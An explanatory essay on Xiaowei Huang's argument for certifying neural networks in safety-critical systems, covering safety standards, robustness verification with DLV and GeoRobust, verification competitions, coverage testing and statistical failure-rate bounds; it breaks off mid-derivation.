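# Xiaowei Huang's Case for Verifying and Certifying AI Systems, and Its Limits

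## The argument that AI in safety-critical use should be certified

Xiaowei Huang is a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool who studies how to check neural networks, large language models and AI agents before people rely on them. He founded the university's Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory, whose mission, according to his university page, is that every AI system in a safety-critical setting "should come with a certification guarantee". A setting is safety-critical when a failure can kill or injure people, as in a car's brakes or an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers in those industries have long had to show that their software is safe before anyone may use it, and Huang argues that software that learns its behaviour from data should have to meet the same requirement. He has worked on methods that could meet it since 2017, when his group published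 DLV, one of the first programs for proving properties of deep neural networks. Nearly all of the papers have several authors, so the argument is also his collaborators' work.

### What safety-critical software has to show

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification checks a system against that statement, by proof or by a bound on how often the system fails. Validation checks that the system meets the needs of its users in the setting where it will run. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, which matters because a system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification is wrong. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and examines the results. It can find faults, but it cannot prove that none remain unless the tester tries every possible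 input.

A safety case, which Huang's papers usually call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Certification is the acceptance of a system for use, on evidence that it meets a required standard. In the car and aircraft industries, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a manufacturer must demonstrate to an authority before deployment that its product behaves correctly with respect to a set of high-level requirements. Machine learning researchers also use "certified" in a much narrower sense, to mean there is a proof that a model's answer for one particular input stays the same when that input changes slightly. Such a robustness certificate may become evidence in a safety case, but it does not mean that an authority has accepted the system.

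Three standards recur in this literature. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform a safety function. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a limit on dangerous failures. At the strictest level, a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail dangerously on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Developers grade each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation and how well a driver could control it. The grade determines how rigorous the development must be.

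DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists objectives for the development process instead of setting a failure rate. The list grows with the consequences of failure, up to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. In a conference talk, *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, Huang (2022) summarises the logic behind such standards as describing the processes that produce high-quality software, then requiring evidence from the whole life cycle that the developer carried them out.

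All three standards deal mainly with malfunctions. But a camera-based braking system can work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian in fog. A fourth standard, ISO 21448, addresses such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which Huang co-wrote, identifies this as the crucial gap for learned components.

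### The four premises

Huang's argument starts from the premise that learned components are now used in systems that can injure people, which few people would dispute today. In 2018 Huang and colleagues pointed to the fatal incidents with self-driving cars. The 2022 talk adds underwater vehicles, inspection drones, electricity grids and medical diagnosis. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that aviation is adopting machine learning for tasks such as perception in poor visibility. According to Bensalem and colleagues, engineers turn to machine learning when they cannot program a function by hand and need a model that also works on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore cannot solve the safety problem in the easiest way, by using conventional software instead.

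The next premise is the norm that a learned component "must also meet the identical functional safety standards" as any other system, as Bensalem and colleagues write. The 2018 survey makes a milder claim. Established industries certify a product before deployment and investigate its unexpected behaviour afterwards, and the survey holds that deep learning needs a similar practice, which it summarises as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". The intuition is strong, because a passenger hurt by a faulty controller has no reason to care whether somebody wrote it or trained it. A critic could reply that a self-driving car replaces a human driver, so the fair comparison is with the human accident rate. This reply works better for whole vehicles than for components, because a perception module inside an emergency braking system has no human counterpart, and the parts around it already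 have safety targets to meet.

Good benchmark results are not enough to show that a component meets such a target. Huang and colleagues write in the 2023 survey that empirical evaluation provides some evidence about performance but "cannot be regarded as a rigorous justification", especially where safety is at stake. For example, a classifier that gets 99 per cent of its test images right fails on one in a hundred. If every error is dangerous and the test images match real use, that failure rate falls in the weakest of the four IEC 61508 levels. The strictest level requires a rate more than a hundred times lower.

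The supposition about real use is also generous, because a benchmark is a fixed sample and the inputs that arrive in operation may follow a different pattern. An average also does not reveal adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight, often imperceptible change that makes the model get them wrong. Other certification researchers also distinguish accuracy from a safety guarantee. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), a literature review focused on transport, excluded papers that reported better accuracy without any safety guarantee.

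The last premise is that technical methods can supply the missing evidence. The 2018 survey names verification and testing as the methods for certification. It leaves out adversarial attacks and the defences against them, on the ground that neither yields clear assurance evidence. The 2023 survey looks to mathematical proofs about performance, such as statistical guarantees, which bound a model's error rate at a stated level of confidence. This premise is the least established of the four. Bensalem and colleagues observe that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees", and they leave to future work the derivation that would combine their partial guarantees into one. The premise is safest read as a claim about what research can deliver, since engineers could not yet give regulators that evidence.

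### Standards that presuppose a specification

The demand for identical standards is hard to meet in practice because the standards require traceability. A programmer who writes a routine for lowering the landing gear can trace each part of the code to a requirement. Nobody can do the same for the parameters of a neural network, because training set them from examples and no single parameter corresponds to anything in a requirements document.

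SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint committee on this problem. Its briefing to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes why current certification does not fit machine learning. Current certification relies on engineering from requirements, on designs written for people to read and audit, and on source code that can be traced to functional requirements. Machine learning starts from data, people cannot directly understand the model's design, and the low-level design that the machine produces does not trace directly to functional needs. An earlier gap analysis by the same committee, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, was meant to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

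One proposal is to use the training data as the specification. Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification" and conclude that developers need a systematic way to collect, clean and label data. But examples define the right answer only for the inputs that were sampled. How much more a developer can specify depends on the task. An error-rate threshold is fairly easy to state for detecting objects in images. For a controller that learns by trial and error, the developer has to translate the safety requirement into a reward signal, which specifies what the system must not do far less directly.

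Huang's own approach is to specify properties one at a time. In a later version of the talk, Huang, in *Algorithmic Perspectives on the Certification of Machine Learning*, writes such properties as logical formulas. The core of the one for robustness is:

|P(ŷ | x + r, w) − P(ŷ | x, w)| ≤ ε, for every r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ c

Here x is the input, w the model's parameters, ŷ the model's predicted label and r a change to the input. The formula requires the model's probability for its predicted label to change by at most ε when the input changes by at most c. A computer can, in principle, check a statement like this. However, the formula only restricts how the answer may change and does not define a pedestrian. Specification is also only part of the difficulty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a French working group of aeronautics, automotive and railway partners, lists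 "specifiability" as one of seven main challenges, alongside others such as data quality and explainability.

Bensalem and colleagues write that engineers can sometimes build conventional software or hardware with ultra-high reliability because specifications and requirements are available. They concede that this is "unlikely" for machine learning models, because the specifications are missing and the learning process is complex. Engineers can also sometimes argue that conventional safety-critical software is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults at all. Bensalem and colleagues concede that this argument can't be made for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find.

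Bensalem and colleagues conclude from this that the methods of design and implementation have to change, rather than lowering the safety standard for learned components or keeping them out of critical functions. They would pair the model with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each input during use and warns when the model may be about to make a wrong decision, and seek a guarantee for the pair. They also favour a "probabilistic" view of safety over a "binary" one in which engineers establish a definite boundary and operate freely inside it.

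This changes what "identical" can mean. A learned component can be held to the same limit on risk as the parts around it, but it cannot show compliance in the same way, because part of the usual method is unavailable. The premise still holds if it is read as a demand about risk. On that reading, if the limit stays the same and ultra-high reliability is unlikely, learned components cannot be used for the most critical functions until a monitor or some other safeguard makes up the shortfall in reliability.

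### A certification framework in five parts

Huang's 2022 talk organises the methods for gathering evidence under the initials F.E.V.E.R.:

- Falsification looks for evidence of a model's weaknesses, through adversarial attacks, testing and random sampling.
- Explanation identifies what in an input led to the output, since a model can reach a correct answer for a bad reason.
- Verification determines whether the model satisfies a stated property.
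- Enhancement improves the model or its training so that it does better on the properties in question.
- Reliability estimates the probability that the system will run without failure for a given time in a given environment.

In the workflow of Bensalem and colleagues, developers use formal verification, which is resource-intensive, only when falsification and explanation find no more errors. They use the failures they do find for enhancement. Checks before deployment can still be insufficient because the model is too large or the environment is unpredictable, and developers then have to supplement them with a reliability estimate based on data recorded in use. Huang's later talk adds safety assurance, the process of combining all five parts into a safety argument.

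The 2018 formula listed explanation alongside certification, as something to provide when a product behaved unexpectedly. In his 2022 talk, Huang repeats the formula but also makes explanation part of the certification framework, saying that certification needs correct explanations as well as correct classifications. Standards for conventional software had less need for this condition because an auditor could read the code.

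Huang concludes in both talks that no single tool or method can certify deep learning, that none of the framework's five parts is sophisticated yet, and that the interfaces between those parts also need work.

### Certification rules in late 2026

Huang contributes to G-34/WG-114, a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee formed in 2019. Its main task is to write a standard, designated ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. The target date has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of EUROCAE's page for the working group gave 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the committee had some 1,800 comments from a first ballot to work through and was aiming for June 2026. The current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in mid-2027.

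The draft that the committee presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also stops at assurance level C, the middle of the aviation scale, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure would have graver consequences. Existing standards continue to govern the rest of the aircraft. This comes close to turning the concession by Bensalem and colleagues into a rule, because learned components get their own route to approval but cannot use it for the most critical functions. The committee is further from Huang on the nature of the evidence. Its briefing describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which satisfies his objection to benchmarks only if rigorous evidence shows that a model meets the thresholds.

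The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's approach, "learning assurance", partly replaces the missing specification. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that it centres on defining how and under what conditions the system will operate.

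Outside aviation, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight and technical robustness, among other things, for "high-risk" AI systems. In the later talk, Huang translated the Act's requirements into technical properties such as robustness, security and fairness. In the 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues complained that regulations lack the workable measures that industrial standards usually recommend. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

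## Proving that an image classifier is safe around one input

Huang began with proofs of a narrow property of image classifiers: a slight change to an image should not change the class that the network gives it. Adversarial examples violate this property. Artificial noise can produce them, and so can cropping, resizing or a change of lighting. An attacker does not need the network's training data, and an image that fools one network often fools another with a different design.

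### Pointwise robustness

Nobody can write down a complete specification of what a stop sign looks like. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced it with a requirement that a computer can check. They start from an image x and a region η around it, which the user chooses so that a person would assign the same class to every image inside. The network N is safe at x if it does the same:

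N(y) = N(x), for every y in η, where η = {y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ d}

N(y) is the class that the network assigns to y, and d is the greatest distance from x that the user allows. Researchers call this property pointwise robustness, and a proof of it is a robustness certificate for x. A network that gives every image in η the same wrong class counts as safe, because the definition requires only that the class be the same throughout η. The definition also does not cover images outside η or account for how likely each image is to occur in use.

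### How DLV searches the region

The region contains infinitely many points if pixel values can be any real number. In a digital image, each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the region is finite but still far too large to search in full. The standard test images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

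DLV, the program that Huang and colleagues built, therefore searches in steps called manipulations. A manipulation changes some of the values in the image by a set amount, and the user can choose manipulations to represent scratches, say, or a different camera angle. The procedure runs as follows:

1. DLV applies the manipulations to x one after another, in every possible sequence, until each sequence leaves the region. It checks the class at every point on the way.
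2. If the class never changes, DLV moves to the next layer of the network. There it works with activations, the numbers that the layer's neurons output. It computes a region of activations that covers the previous region, and a finer set of manipulations.
3. It repeats the search in each layer until it finds a change of class or reaches the output. When it finds a change in a hidden layer, it looks for an input image that produces those activations, and discards the result if there is none.

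The last two steps rely heavily on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. DLV is a white-box method, meaning that it uses the network's internal parameters. It goes through the layers because deeper layers are thought to represent an image in a form that separates the classes more cleanly.

The search proves safety for the whole region only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if breaking it into smaller steps would not reveal a change of class that is missed by checking only its two end points. Huang and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with minimal manipulations finds an adversarial example whenever one exists in the region. With coarser steps, "safe" means only that the search found no change of class at the points it visited.

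They illustrate the difference with a small network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and is more than 99 per cent accurate. The input is the point (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends one unit from it in each direction along both axes. With steps of one unit, DLV checks the original point and the eight around it. The network assigns all nine the same class, so it is safe with respect to those manipulations, even though the class changes elsewhere in the region.

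DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects two of its 20 neurons. It computes ranges for their activations that cover the original square, and takes finer steps within those ranges. Translated back into the plane, these steps fall between the original nine points, and one lands on a point that the network classifies differently. The verdict changes from safe to unsafe, although the network, the input and the region are the same.

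### What the experiments covered

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop, on networks that were realistic for the time. The network for handwritten digits had 600,810 parameters. For each image, DLV varied at most 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found that changing 100 or fewer activations changed the class. When they limited the search to 40 activations, DLV could analyze the whole network and report some images as safe.

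On German traffic signs, DLV altered a stop sign so that the network classified it as a 30 speed limit with 79 per cent confidence. The search took about 20 minutes. DLV took seconds to alter an 80 limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 limit with 99 per cent confidence.

The largest network was VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV examined its second layer, which has 3,211,264 activations, and varied at most 20,000 of them. For one photograph of a street sign, changing 6,346 activations was enough to make the network classify it as a bird house. For another photograph, DLV found no adversarial example and reported the image as safe.

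The claim that DLV "scales to VGG16" is therefore weaker than it sounds. The 20,000 activations were about 0.6 per cent of the layer, and the search held the rest fixed. DLV selects the activations furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information. That is a sensible way to look for a failure, but it gives no assurance about the other activations. The step size was also as large as the permitted change, so DLV tried each selected activation at only three values: the original, one unit higher and one unit lower.

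Steps this coarse undermine the minimality assumption. Unlike pixels, activations in a hidden layer have no smallest possible step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. They also found that refining the steps exactly from layer to layer made them too small for the search to finish in an acceptable time, so DLV refines them only approximately.

To keep the search manageable, DLV also divides the selected activations into small groups, called features, and treats the groups as independent, so that it can search them one at a time. For groups of sizes d₁ to dₘ, this reduces the size of the problem from the order of 2^(d₁ + … + dₘ) to the order of 2^d₁ + … + 2^dₘ. In the digit experiment, with 150 activations in groups of five, the size falls from about 10⁴⁵ to 960. But if the class changes only when two groups change together in a particular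 way, the search can miss the change.

These assumptions matter only when DLV reports a network as safe. When it reports a network as unsafe, anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the wrong class. Other methods could already find adversarial examples about as well. In a comparison on 500 images of digits, DLV succeeded on 98 per cent at its most generous setting, and two existing attacks succeeded on 97 and 99 per cent. DLV added the ability to rule adversarial examples out, but in practice it could do this only for a small, coarsely sampled part of the region.

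### Why larger networks are hard to verify

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a rival method from the same period that does not use sampling. It is a solver for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The solver encodes the whole network as a set of constraints and reasons about continuous ranges of inputs, so it cannot miss a failure that lies between sampled points. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype's networks each have five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

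Huang and colleagues doubted that this approach would scale to practical networks, since their own digit classifier had 630,016 ReLUs. They wrote that the benefits of handling continuous spaces directly were "not yet clear", but their two-dimensional example shows one, because the class changed between the nine points. They also concluded that DLV's own computation grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

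Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Such an algorithm could also be used to efficiently solve many other problems believed to be hard. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

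A benchmark by Edoardo Manino links neural network verification to a standard NP-complete problem, which is deciding whether any assignment of true-or-false values to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Manino turns each formula into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if such an assignment exists, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve this problem quickly for every formula.

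NP-completeness applies to the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. The annual VNN-COMP competition measures how much easier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools now use much the same method. They compute upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output for any input in the region. If the bounds show that the original class always scores highest, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as a certain ReLU being on or off, and tries again on each.

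A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region never needs splitting. The difficulty therefore depends on how far the inputs can vary as well as on the size of the network. The winning tool in 2025, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
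| Image generators for driving scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

This is a large advance on the methods of 2017. ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. Tools that reason about the whole network can now handle VGG16, which answers the doubt that Huang and colleagues raised about Reluplex. These tools also prove the property for continuous regions, which DLV did not do.

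Size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can verify. The vision transformers have about a thousandth of the parameters of a standard model of that type, yet α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 cases undecided. Their internal operations are more varied than ReLUs and harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had also removed the cases that were easy to prove or refute, so the share solved on ordinary images would be higher. There were no proofs for the traffic sign networks, which were trained on the German signs that DLV used. These networks were of an unusual type that stores most parameters as plus or minus one, and nearly every test ended in a counterexample because they were not robust.

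Huang and other co-authors conceded in 2023 that verifiers can handle only a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs. Most of the competition results fit this limit. The image generators, for example, have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. VGG16 is an exception because some of its 18 tests vary every input value. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists VGG16 as the largest network, and the vision transformers are no larger than before.

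Proof works best for networks with few inputs. In one 2025 benchmark, networks certify that a controller will keep a physical system within safe limits, and verification tools must prove this for every possible state of the system, not just for a small region around one example. The systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cases. Such proofs can give a controller a guarantee that covers its whole operating range. A camera-based classifier cannot get that guarantee in the same way, because it has thousands of inputs and no formula defines the right answer for every image.

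Anyone who wants to use such proofs as evidence for certification also has to trust the verifier. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, for which "proved" was always wrong. Kaulen and colleagues record that NeuralSAT, which came second overall, returned that answer 12 times, and another tool, CORA, returned it 18 times. Ladner and colleagues explain a subtler problem with rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the boundary between two classes can differ from one machine to another. As one remedy, the organisers hope to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

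### Changes that matter on the road

Critics of this kind of verification question whether the proofs, even when correct, cover the right failures. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that resistance to small pixel changes is "inadequate to guarantee safe deployment" in applications such as autonomous driving. A classifier used for driving must also handle changes in contrast and brightness, and objects that appear rotated, shifted or at a different size. The criticism applies to the whole field, including DLV. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixel values by a large amount, which puts the rotated image outside the region that a pixel-based proof covers.

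DLV's definition allowed for such changes, since users could choose manipulations that represent a different camera angle. The experiments, however, changed individual pixels and activations. Huang's group addressed geometric changes directly in GeoRobust, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, presented with Huang as a co-author. GeoRobust searches over the angle of rotation, the scale and the horizontal and vertical shift. That is four numbers, however many pixels the image has. For each combination θ it transforms the image x and computes a margin:

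ℓ(θ) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

If the margin stays above zero for every θ in the permitted range, the network is robust at x. GeoRobust treats the range as a box and evaluates the margin at its centre. It then divides the box into thirds along each dimension, picks out the smaller boxes most likely to contain the lowest margin, and divides those in turn. This black-box method needs only the network's outputs, so the number of neurons has little effect on the computation required. The computation depends mainly on the number of transformations and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with that number.

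Wang and colleagues tested 18 image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, a 10 per cent change of scale and shifts of about 22 pixels. The best classified 85.6 per cent of the original images correctly, and GeoRobust verified 58.2 per cent. On ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the full search averaged 4.5 seconds per image. Training a network on adversarial examples raised its verified accuracy only from 24.2 to 27 per cent, which supports the critics. A network can evidently become more resistant to adversarial changes in pixels without becoming much more resistant to rotation.

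These tests are far closer to road conditions than some in the competition. One VNN-COMP benchmark involves a moving camera, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

However, "verified" is a weaker claim here than in the competition. To show that the margin never falls below zero, GeoRobust needs a limit on how steeply the margin can change between the points it has evaluated. It assumes that such a limit, known as a Lipschitz constant, exists and estimates it from the steepest slope found so far. If the margin drops more sharply somewhere between those points, the estimated lower bound can be too high, and GeoRobust can report an image as safe when it is not. DLV's nine points left the same kind of gap. The risk is smaller with four dimensions than with thousands, and in most of the comparisons GeoRobust's verified accuracy matched the result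 of a dense grid search, although a grid search also checks only a finite number of points.

Batten and colleagues close this gap by computing limits on each pixel's value that hold across the whole range of a transformation and passing them to a conventional verifier. Their experiments use only the handwritten digits and CIFAR10, a set of small colour images. Engineers can therefore have a strict proof about rotation for a small network or an estimated bound for a large one. For changes such as fog or a partly hidden pedestrian, they would have to describe the possible variations with a few parameters before either method could search them.

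## From proof to testing and statistical guarantees

On his University of Liverpool page, as it stood in 2026, Huang divides a decade of his work into four stages. He calls formal verification, the approach behind DLV, "the gold standard", but says it is NP-hard and does not scale to the networks that companies deploy. So his group turned to generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. These bounds became tighter but are "still loose for large models", so he moved on to statistical guarantees, which he calls "the practical sweet spot", and most recently to generative AI.

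The generalisation bounds came from PAC-Bayesian theory. Huang (2021) explains in his talk slides, *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning*, that they take account of how far training moved the network's weights. His group added a measure of how similar the weights of different neurons are. The bounds are attractive because calculating them needs no test inputs, but a true bound can be too loose to be useful. If it guarantees only that a network errs on fewer than 40 per cent of inputs, it cannot support a target of one error in 10,000.

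Alongside verification, Huang's group also adapted the testing methods that aviation and car standards already require for conventional software.

### Coverage testing for neurons

Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. The simplest kind, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. For the most critical aviation software, developers have to meet a stricter criterion from NASA called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Their tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

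| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for b, and of tests 1 and 4 for c.

This criterion is of little use on the code of a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic for every input, because what the network has learned is in its weights. Sun and colleagues therefore apply the criterion to neurons, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, requires two test inputs for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Both neurons must switch on or off between the two inputs, while every other neuron in the earlier layer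 stays on or stays off.

This is much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage, an older criterion that only requires the tests to switch on each neuron once. Huang and colleagues liken neuron coverage to statement coverage. A few ordinary training images can bring neuron coverage to 100 per cent. On ten classifiers of handwritten digits, images of the digit 0 alone took it above 90 per cent. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as the test set included more of the ten digits, so it is at least sensitive to variety in the test images.

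The analogy with MC/DC is loose. MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage fixes only whether the other neurons are on or off, so their values can still change. As a result, a pair of neurons can count as covered even when a third neuron caused the effect. In the worked example in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, one neuron switches off, falling from 0.4 to 0, and a neuron in the next layer also switches off, dropping from 0.8 to −14. The pair counts as covered, but almost all of the drop comes from a third neuron, which has a weight of −7 and rises from 0 to 2 while staying on. Switching off the first neuron alone would have lowered the later one only to 0, which still counts as on. Sun and colleagues add three more criteria that track changes in value, since on-off switches do not capture everything a network does.

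Generating tests that meet such criteria is the job of DeepConcolic, the tool that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. "Concolic" joins "concrete" and "symbolic", because the method runs the network on a real input and then reasons about the result with equations. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

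1. DeepConcolic picks a target that the existing tests do not cover, such as a certain pair of neurons.
2. It runs the network on an existing input and notes which ReLUs are on. Once these on-off states are fixed, apart from those the target requires to change, the relevant part of the network reduces to linear equations. A standard solver can then look for the closest input that meets the target.
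3. It rejects the new input if it is too far from the original. Otherwise it adds the input to the test set and compares the network's answers on the two. If they differ, the new input is an adversarial example.

When a network is too large for the solver, a gradient-based search can take the solver's place. On the ten digit classifiers, the generated tests covered 87 to 100 per cent of neuron pairs, and 6 to 19 per cent of the tests were adversarial examples.

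DeepConcolic assumes that each new image has the same correct answer as the nearby original. This means it can reveal only failures of robustness, so a network that misses pedestrians in fog could pass. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), from Huang's group, likens the tool to conventional software testing, which also raises confidence without guaranteeing correctness.

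### Whether coverage finds faults

The first challenge came in Montreal in May 2019, in the same conference session as a demonstration of DeepConcolic. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples occur throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images are very sparse there. A search designed to find adversarial examples will succeed almost anywhere, so its success is no evidence that high coverage helped. Li, Ma and colleagues described their experiments as preliminary, but the objection applies to the results on the digit classifiers. To show that coverage contributed, researchers would need to compare the search with an equally intensive one that ignored coverage.

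Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment. They modified two standard attack algorithms so that the attacks also activated more neurons. With these they generated 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects, with 64 results for each:

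| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (successful attacks) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread across the network's possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, since trying to raise it can make the tests worse, though they do not call it useless. Their study is weaker evidence against Huang's own criteria, because it tested only neuron coverage, which Sun and colleagues had already dismissed as too easy to satisfy.

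Studies of other criteria have been mostly unfavourable too. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that improving coverage did not help make networks more robust. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several criteria and found many of them insensitive both to the variety of the tests and to their ability to find defects. Yan and colleagues (2020) were more positive, concluding that structural criteria can complement other kinds. The debate continues with *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a newer criterion meant to improve on the old ones.

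By 2023 Huang and his co-authors had accepted much of the criticism. Bensalem and colleagues write that "neurons do not have clear semantics as variables", and that layers do not correspond to program statements. Coverage may therefore be unrelated to the property the tester cares about, and raising it does not guarantee finding more faults. They apply this assessment to the MC/DC criteria for neurons too, so the concession covers more than the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues did.

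A better criterion might not solve the problem either. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage shows only that the tests exercised the features the network learned. If the training images contained no wheelchairs, the network may have no feature for them, and tests that also omit them can still reach full coverage. A coverage figure also does not translate into a failure rate, which standards such as IEC 61508 limit.

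### From test results to a failure rate

Huang's 2021 talk concludes that errors cannot be eliminated from deep learning, so researchers should aim for an acceptable level of safety and consider how people will use a model. That requires an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use. Bensalem and colleagues use it to define a network's generalisation error:

G = Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x), summed over every possible input x

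N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) the right answer and Op(x) the probability of x occurring in use. The bracket equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. G weights each error by Op(x), so an error on a common input adds more to G than an error on a rare one. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, G is the probability of failure on demand, the measure in IEC 61508, so machine learning researchers and safety engineers can work with the same number. Training may not be able to eliminate all of this error, because people sometimes disagree about what an image shows.

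Nobody can compute G directly, since the sum runs over every possible input. Testing can support a weaker statement, that G is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile and the network gets them all right. If the true failure rate were ε or more, the chance of such a clean run would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The tester needs this chance to be no more than δ, which gives:

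n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

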